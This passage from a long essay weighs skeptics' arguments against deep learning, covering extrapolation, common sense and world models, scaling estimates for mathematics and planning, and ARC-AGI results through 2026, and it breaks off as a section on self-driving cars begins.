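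Tsimenidis's stronger claim, that networks cannot extrapolate at all, is false. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of networks that use tools, trained a network called Mamba on multiplications in which the first number had at most 20 digits. Mamba's accuracy held up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) provides a clearer case, a network with 321 parameters. It trained on binary numbers of two to six digits and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 digits without error in the tests. All ten training runs at that size found the correct rule.

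That network is a neural cellular automaton, which repeatedly applies one small learned rule at every position. Whatever it learns about one digit holds for all of them, which was not true of Marcus's copying networks. Its designers had to choose a structure that suits arithmetic, much as convolution suits images, so its success supports his view that built-in knowledge helps. But it also shows that a network trained by example can learn a rule that holds beyond the examples.

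## The argument from missing world models and common sense

Several critics thought that neither text nor labelled examples could teach a neural network common sense, such as the fact that a cup falls when someone lets go of it. They argued that training only fits a network to the correlations in its data, so it learns which words or pixels go together but not what objects do, what causes what, or what a sentence implies. In their view, a system would need a world model to know those things, an internal representation of objects and their behaviour that lets it predict what will happen.

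### Correlations and causes

In 2018 Marcus illustrated the problem with questions that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had used in an earlier review. One asked whether Prince William or his baby son is the taller, and another whether a polyester shirt would do as an ingredient for a salad. A third asked which of the two ends up with a hole when someone pushes a pin into a carrot. People can answer these without any training. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to solve them with deep learning, which he thought had "little to offer such problems".

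He saw the same weakness in reading. A system that can't tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" can't work out who is leaving whom. He also cited a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a question-answering test. The average accuracy of sixteen networks fell from 75 to 36 percent, which suggests that they were matching words more than understanding the text.

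Marcus's example of a causal mistake was the link between children's height and vocabulary, and made-up numbers show why it is hard to avoid. Suppose that half the children in a group are five years old and half are ten. One five-year-old in ten is tall and one in ten knows the word "democracy", while for the ten-year-olds both figures are nine in ten. Within each age, height and vocabulary are unrelated. In the whole group, 82 percent of the tall children know the word but only 18 percent of the short ones, so a network would be right to use height to predict vocabulary. But if someone could magically make every child tall, the share who know the word would stay at 50 percent:

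P(word | tall) = 0.82, but P(word | do(tall)) = 0.5

The "do" means that someone intervenes to make the child tall instead of observing that the child is tall. No one can calculate the 0.5 from records of height and vocabulary alone, because a world in which growing taller did teach children words could produce the same records.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, ranks reasoning on three levels: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. In May 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting", which placed it on the lowest level, seeing. He was also impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved.

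### The octopus and the table

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, and argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can handle small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

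Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only on text, and accepted that a system could learn meaning from text combined with something else, such as pictures. The amount of text also matters. An octopus that had read only a few years of telegrams would have no useful advice about a bear, but one that had read every survival manual might give good advice without ever seeing a bear, whether or not that counted as understanding.

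LeCun made a more testable claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He pointed out that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and he concluded that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

He thought that video could teach a machine such things because it contains far more information than rewards or labels. A reward is a single number that arrives only occasionally, and a label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries just under ten bits. A system that predicts the rest of a video clip can check its prediction against everything that happens in it. He argued that babies learn mostly by watching in this way. He also wanted the world model to take the system's own actions as an input, so that it would learn causes and could plan. A driver beside a cliff can foresee what turning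 the wheel would do, but a trial-and-error learner without a world model would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn the same thing.

### Grape juice, a bathing suit and fried eggs

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis extended the argument to GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), with short prompts that the model had continued badly. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague who had it ran the tests for them.

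| Situation in the prompt | How GPT-3 continued |
|---|---|
| Someone thirsty, with a bad cold, has cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | The person drinks it and dies |
| A dining table is too wide for a doorway | Remove the door, saw it in half and take away the top half |
| A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | Wear the bathing suit to court |
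| Someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday and asks where they are | The person has a lot of clothes |

In another test, GPT-3's response gave no sign that juice containing suntan lotion was dangerous. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They thought it had written that the drinker died in the earlier test because similar words often follow a story about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway.

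They themselves reported that GPT-3 correctly called the drink safe when they presented the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. The correct answer doesn't show that it had the knowledge either, because the question had only two options and a random guess would be right half the time.

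The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the record for walking across the English Channel and answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a June 2022 essay for The Economist, Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

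GPT-3 did better on some of these questions when the prompt described a clever question-answering bot that would reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. According to slides from the National Academies, which cite a 2023 article by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, GPT-3 then correctly answered a normal question about the 1992 Olympics and replied "Nonsense" to two of Hofstadter's questions, including the one about the English Channel. Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that some of the cluelessness came from GPT-3's training to continue a text in the same spirit.

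### How later models did on such questions

Most of the failures did not last long. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls collecting silly answers from GPT-2 in 2019, when LeCun played down his objections as being only about mathematics. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried many of the same prompts on GPT-3, which got most of them right. That month he and Marcus debated whether larger models would keep improving. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, writes that Marcus, Davis, Hofstadter and Pinker were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

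GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail (*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2023). The model suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows of three and laying the laptop on top. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 easily answered the kind of physical question LeCun had thought even a GPT-5000 could not.

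Published prompts may end up in the training data of later models. Marcus told the grape juice story again in Nautilus in 2022, and transcripts of LeCun's interview are on the web, so a later model's training data may explain what happens to an object on a pushed table. A correct answer to either question therefore proves little about that model. Stacking eggs under a laptop is better evidence because the task was probably new to GPT-4. But Bubeck's team chose which answers to print, just as Marcus and Davis had. A list of one model's failures is also biased against that model, so the next model should do somewhat better on it even if it is no more capable.

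### Sentences that need common sense

Benchmarks avoid some of this cherry-picking. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test using pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which one "it" refers to, and Levesque wanted pairs that a program could not solve by counting which words tend to appear together. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 percent of a related set of pronoun questions right, and no program reached the second round.

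These are later scores on the standard set of 273 sentences, where guessing would get about half right:

| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google's combination of several language models | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on similar sentences | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a much larger set of similar sentences | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, with no examples | 2020 | 88.3% |

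Contamination affected this test too. OpenAI found 132 of the test sentences in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format. The model scored 2.6 percent lower on the sentences that were not in the training data, so memorization does not explain most of its result.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Marcus, Davis, Vid Kocijan and two other researchers accepted that systems had passed 90 percent on the test by 2019, but not that these systems had common sense. Some of the test's sentences contained word associations that gave away the answer. WinoGrande, a larger set filtered to remove such clues, was harder. RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent on it, compared with 94 percent for people, and GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023.

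The test did not measure common sense as well as its designers had hoped, but the scores are still evidence against the prediction that deep learning had little to offer on such problems. Although Marcus had called for "entirely different sorts of tools", most of the progress on the test came from ordinary language models.

### Cause and effect in text

Language models also did surprisingly well on causal questions. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right 97 percent of the time, 13 points better than the best earlier algorithm. The earlier algorithms used measurements of the variables, while GPT-4 relied on human knowledge it had learned from text. The researchers also found signs that GPT-4 had memorized part of the dataset.

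In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave models a list of correlations and asked whether a causal claim followed. The variables had names like A, B and C, so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge of real causes. The 17 models tested did little better than chance. Fine-tuning raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables. These tests predate models that write out long reasoning, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

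Together the studies show that Pearl's argument applies to systems given only measurements, which in general cannot infer the effects of actions from them. But text contains many reports of what happened when people did something, and a model can learn from these without inferring causes from raw data.

### Maps inside the networks

Correct answers might come from a world model or from many shallow associations, so researchers also looked inside the networks. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorization, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began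 with it. On those games, its error rate was 0.02 percent.

Li's team then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong for 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about a quarter when the first network was untrained. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team changed the internal activity until the probe read a different board. The network's predictions changed to suit the new board, with an average error of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. This is strong evidence that a network can build and use a model of a small world by learning to predict sequences.

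*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, reported mixed results for transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from their predictions had streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. The researchers also tested whether the networks allowed the same continuations after routes that led to the same place, and different continuations after routes that led to different places. The networks did badly on these tests, and when the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, the accuracy of the directions fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

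Othello networks trained on random games did well on the same measures, but those trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal much less of the rules. Most text is more like the championship games in this respect, since people seldom write down what no sensible person would do.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense and changed with the sample of solar systems, even though Newton's law had produced all the orbits. These results support Marcus's complaint in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that language models lack "robust world models", which he stands by "100%". They give less support to the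 claim that progress would stall, because the networks predicted well in ordinary conditions and more varied training data can repair some of the faults.

### Learning from video

LeCun's own remedy, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has had mixed results. He explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a language model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 words, but nobody can list every way a video might continue. He therefore wanted networks to predict an abstract summary of the next clip instead of its pixels. A network can make this prediction trivially easy by producing the same summary for every clip, a failure called collapse, so training has to force the summaries to differ.

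In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues tested a JEPA network trained on natural video. They showed it pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured how far its predictions were from what happened. On one benchmark, its error was larger for the impossible clip in 98 percent of the pairs, while networks that predicted pixels were near chance. But on IntPhys 2, a harder successor released within months, most models, including JEPA networks, scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

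Video generators have similarly produced clips that look realistic but get the physics wrong. For Physics-IQ, a benchmark from January 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events such as collisions and spills, then asked video generators to continue the clips. A score of 100 means a continuation matches the real event as closely as a second filming of it does. The best system scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora, whose clips were the hardest to tell from real film, scored 10. Video models have changed quickly since then, so these scores may not reflect current systems.

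### Hofstadter and LeCun since then

Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In a June 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he admitted he was surprised that deep thinking could emerge from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He now found it conceivable that AI would make humans as insignificant as cockroaches, and he called this terrifying. The change was less sudden than it looked. He had already told Google engineers in 2014 that their work terrified him, and his Economist essay ended by asking readers not to hold him to his guess that conscious machines were decades away.

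LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. At the CES trade fair in January 2025, he said there was "absolutely no way" that current ones would reach human intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. He has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). This gives him a commercial interest in the claim, though he made it long before he had the company. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) quotes him, in French, telling a Paris audience in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence.

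His evidence has changed. In 2022 he named a question that he said a text-trained model would never learn to answer, but such models now answer questions of that kind. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (October 2026), he grants that they excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He points instead to the lack of robots that can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, an objection that better chatbot answers would not meet.

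## The argument from weak reasoning in mathematics and planning

LeCun's remark that language models excel at mathematics would have surprised most researchers in 2021, when the strongest quantitative evidence for doubts about scaling came from mathematics. Teams at Berkeley and OpenAI had measured how slowly language models improved at it with size. Both extrapolated the trend and concluded that strong performance would require models too large to build.

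### Two extrapolations

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. In one, the solver has to work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (seven). Each problem has a single final answer, so a program can mark it. The team also gave several university students 20 problems each. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Language models solved between 3.0 and 6.9 percent of problems.

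Model size made almost no difference to accuracy. Four versions of GPT-2, with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.4, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.9 percent. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 5.2 percent, though without the extra mathematical training given to GPT-2. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent, assuming that accuracy rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in size. They called a model of that size impractical and concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

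A rough calculation reproduces their figure. Between the smallest and the largest GPT-2, accuracy rose by 1.5 points while the parameter count grew 15-fold, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion parameters times 10^26 is about 10^35. The estimate therefore extrapolates a small rise over roughly one order of magnitude across 26 more.

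Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced an easier test, GSM8K, made up of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The team thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. After fine-tuning GPT-3 models of several sizes, they "naively" estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 percent. They attributed this to the way language models write, one token after another with no means of going back, so that a single mistake usually ruins the rest of the solution.

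Two of the results are enough to redo this estimate. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent and the 175-billion one about 35 percent, which is 9.8 points per tenfold increase:

accuracy ≈ 35 + 9.8 × log₁₀(N / 175 billion)

The formula reaches 80 percent when N, the number of parameters, is about 7 × 10^15, close to the team's figure.

### What Gopher gained from its size

That December, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published a broader study, *Scaling Language Models* (2021). They trained six models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens to isolate the effect of size. They then compared the largest, Gopher, with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher improved on the smaller models by more than 25 percent on 79 tasks and made no gain on 16. Accuracy at recognizing figures of speech rose from 16.8 to 52.7 percent.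 Gains in mathematics, logic and common sense were much smaller, and Gopher did worse than some smaller models on high school mathematics and abstract algebra. Rae and colleagues wrote that for certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

Marcus drew on this research three months later in Nautilus, where he wrote that scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and suggested that deep learning might already be running into its limits. This is a fair account of what DeepMind found about reasoning, but a poor account of what it found about truthfulness. Gopher did better than the smaller models in its family on a test of resisting common falsehoods, although several other families of models had got worse with size. Rae and colleagues thought the gains in common sense were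 small largely because the smaller models already did fairly well.

The way DeepMind scored the tasks matters more. Every task was multiple choice except the tests of text prediction. DeepMind took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so Gopher never wrote out any working. All six models were also trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest according to DeepMind's revised advice of 2022.

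### Writing out the steps

Hendrycks's team had found that models became less accurate when they wrote a solution before the answer. Cobbe's team found the opposite on an easier set of problems. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent of them when fine-tuned to write the steps as well as the answer, but only 5.2 percent when fine-tuned to give the answer alone.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got a much larger improvement without any fine-tuning. They put eight worked examples in the prompt before a new question, each with its reasoning in plain sentences. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples left out the reasoning. When they included it, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

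These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (a later version) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Google's PaLM is the most useful row because the model comes in three sizes. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 13 points when PaLM gave only answers, and nearly 53 when it wrote out steps. The rate of improvement with size that the 2021 estimates relied on depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. The smallest PaLM did slightly worse with steps. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which probably explains the disappointing result at Berkeley.

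The steps helped because the model worked through them in order. They also gave it more computation for harder problems, since a model runs the whole network again for each token, but that alone did not explain the improvement. When Wei's team had a model write a row of dots in place of the steps, it did no better than before. It also did no better when it explained itself after answering, so the steps were not simply bringing relevant facts to mind. The team read 50 solutions in which a 137-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but two. In a sample of 50 wrong solutions, 46 percent were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or a missing step.

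### Sampling and checking

The other improvement was to let a model try a problem many times. Cobbe's team trained a second network, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The first network wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so adding the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. Accuracy dropped when the model wrote more than 400 solutions per problem. Cobbe and colleagues thought this happened because a long enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

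*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) replaced the verifier with a vote, sampling 40 solutions and keeping the most common final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Voting works because correct solutions agree on the final answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. If a model finds the right answer in 40 percent of its attempts and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent of the time, one attempt will usually fail, but in 40 attempts the right answer gets about 16 votes and no wrong answer gets more than about 4. Voting doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, and it requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and proofs.

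Google also trained PaLM further on mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and web pages containing formulas, and kept the formulas intact. They called the resulting model Minerva.

### The estimates against the results

| Date | System | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
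|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | | 6.9% |
| October 2021 | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 175 billion | 35% | |
| October 2021 | GPT-3 with a verifier | 175 billion each | 55% | |
| March 2022 | PaLM, steps and voting | 540 billion | 74.4% | |
| June 2022 | Minerva, steps and voting | 62 billion | 68.5% | 43.4% |
| June 2022 | Minerva, steps and voting | 540 billion | 78.5% | 50.3% |
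| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 1.5 billion | | 84.9% (500 problems) |

A model with 62 billion parameters reached 40 percent on MATH 15 months after the projection that this would take 10^35 parameters. On GSM8K, the formula above predicts about 40 percent for a model the size of the largest Minerva, which scored nearly twice that. A model following the earlier trend would have needed about 9,000 times as many parameters to match Minerva's score.

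Minerva just missed 80 percent on GSM8K. OpenAI reported 92 percent for GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size. That December, *TinyGSM*, by Bingbin Liu, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, reported 81.5 percent for a 1.3-billion-parameter model used with a verifier of the same size. Each of the two models was more than seven million times smaller than the model Cobbe's team had extrapolated to.

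The small models depended on larger ones for training data. GPT-3.5 wrote all 12.3 million practice problems and solutions in TinyGSM. The distilled model in the last row learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which is hundreds of times its size. According to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the distilled model solved only 22.3 percent of the problems from a harder competition, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Still, the 2021 estimates of how large a model had to be to solve the easier problems were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

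Memorization is another worry, since both tests are public. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on them than on GSM8K, but the strongest models scored almost the same.

Mathematicians then wrote harder tests. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with original problems that can take specialists hours or days, and the best models solved under 2 percent. Its hardest part, Tier 4, followed in July 2025, when the top score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent for its new model. That score calls for some caution because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI also had to correct the test in June 2026 after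 finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. But Epoch AI measured almost the same score itself on the corrected problems and declared Tier 4 saturated.

### Moving blocks

Methods for solving mathematics problems are well known and all over the web, so Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University thought planning was a better test of reasoning. They used Blocksworld, a decades-old exercise in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. The prompt gives the model the rules, the starting position and the goal. The model lists its moves, and a program checks whether the plan works. Most of the problems have only three to five blocks.

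They also made a disguised version with the same rules but unrelated words in place of the familiar ones, so the model might have to "attack" or "feast" where it used to pick up a block or lift it off another. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the words. A language model that relies on having read about blocks should fail on the disguised one.

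Their *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compares several generations on 600 problems:

| Model | Released | Blocksworld | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The results for the first two models strongly support the skeptics. Llama did almost twice as well as GPT-4 on the ordinary problems but was no closer to solving the disguised ones, so the improvement was not in general planning ability. The third model, o1-preview, was OpenAI's first release trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering. It did better on the disguised problems but still failed nearly half of them. It solved only 23.6 percent of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, even in the ordinary wording. A standard planner solved each problem in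 the original set in a fraction of a second.

The gap has since narrowed. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on planning problems, including far larger ones. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words still lowered all three models' scores, but by less than in earlier studies. Current models therefore seem to plan, though they still depend partly on familiar words.

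### Chollet's grids

Chollet, whose 2017 remark about diminishing returns Marcus had quoted, designed a test that he hoped nobody could pass by collecting data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. On this view, a high score at chess or translation is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with enough data and compute, as *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) summarizes the argument.

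His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) therefore gives every puzzle its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area, or to move each shape until it hits a wall. People need only basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry to solve the puzzles.

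For years, results on ARC-AGI supported Chollet. Quoted in Willison (2024), he said GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the test, noted in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. It still said that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

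Under Chollet's own definition, a score is less impressive if it takes a lot of compute per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. This objection is now much weaker for the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98 percent of them at 52 cents each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a separate doubt about whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related ones or has only found the correct grid for that puzzle.

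ARC Prize has replaced the test twice. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format with harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent, though the competition limited entrants to a small amount of compute. Google reported 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced fixed puzzles with small games. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, and a system's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with them. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1 percent. By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

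### One model, two scores

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra got two very different results on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and decides what it can see of its own past. A language model keeps nothing between one request and the next unless the harness sends it back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two arrangements:

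| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write for itself | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

OpenAI had complained about the standard arrangement before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its history was compressed.

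TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent in the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent.

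The lower figure is the right one for comparing models, because each is tested the same way. The higher figure seems more relevant to whether deep learning can do the task at all, because the adapter gives no hints about the games and only lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as a person playing would. OpenAI designed those features around its own models, so other companies' systems might benefit less from them. According to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

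A low score on a new version of ARC is poor evidence of a stall, because ARC Prize builds each version from tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. The time models take to raise their scores is more informative, and it was about six months for ARC-AGI-3, compared with more than four years for the original.

### Did the method change?

Chollet did not think that o3 had proved him wrong about language models. He wrote in ARC Prize's post that putting more compute into GPT-4 could not have produced such results, and that enlarging the models of 2019 to 2023 would not have been enough. Kambhampati similarly called o1 a "large reasoning model" to distinguish it from ordinary language models. On this view, the skeptics were right about the systems they were describing, and the companies later built a different kind of system.

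There is good evidence that making models larger did not, by itself, fix their weak reasoning. Models grew much larger over four years, but the ARC score rose by only five points. PaLM, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, solved 8.8 percent of the MATH problems before extra training, even when it wrote out its steps. Hendrycks's team had said that bigger versions of the same models would not be enough and that new algorithms were necessary, which is roughly what happened. Cobbe's team presented its extrapolation as a reason to look for better methods and offered one in the same paper.

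But the first big gain required no change to the network. Wei and colleagues added eight worked examples to the prompts of existing models and tripled the largest PaLM's score. So the weakness in reasoning that DeepMind had measured came at least partly from models answering without writing out their steps. Almost all of the gain went to large models, so prompting alone did not produce it. Later reasoning models get further training, but they are still transformers that learn from data and write one token at a time.

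The skeptics' narrow claim, that size alone would not produce strong mathematical reasoning, has held up well. In Nautilus, Marcus made the broader claim that deep learning itself was hitting a wall, and he cited DeepMind's results as a sign of it. Defending that claim would require counting worked examples, voting and reinforcement learning as departures from deep learning. That is hard to accept, because neural networks do the reasoning in all these methods, and all but reinforcement learning were in print within weeks of his article.

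## The argument from delayed self-driving cars

A model can retry a mathematics problem it gets wrong, and a program can throw away its bad answers, but a car in traffic gets only one attempt. Marcus and Piekniewski both thought that self-driving cars would expose the weaknesses of neural networks to the public, and that the disappointment could cost the whole field of AI its funding.

### From a strange road to an AI winter

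Proponents argued that neural networks cope well with situations that resemble their training data and badly with others. Odd situations on the road, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light or a mattress lying in the fast lane, are individually rare but together common enough that a car meets one regularly. Engineers call them edge cases, and call the whole collection the long tail. Proponents therefore expected that self-driving cars would go on needing human drivers, their makers would miss the dates they had announced, and investors would lose faith and pull their money out of AI in general.

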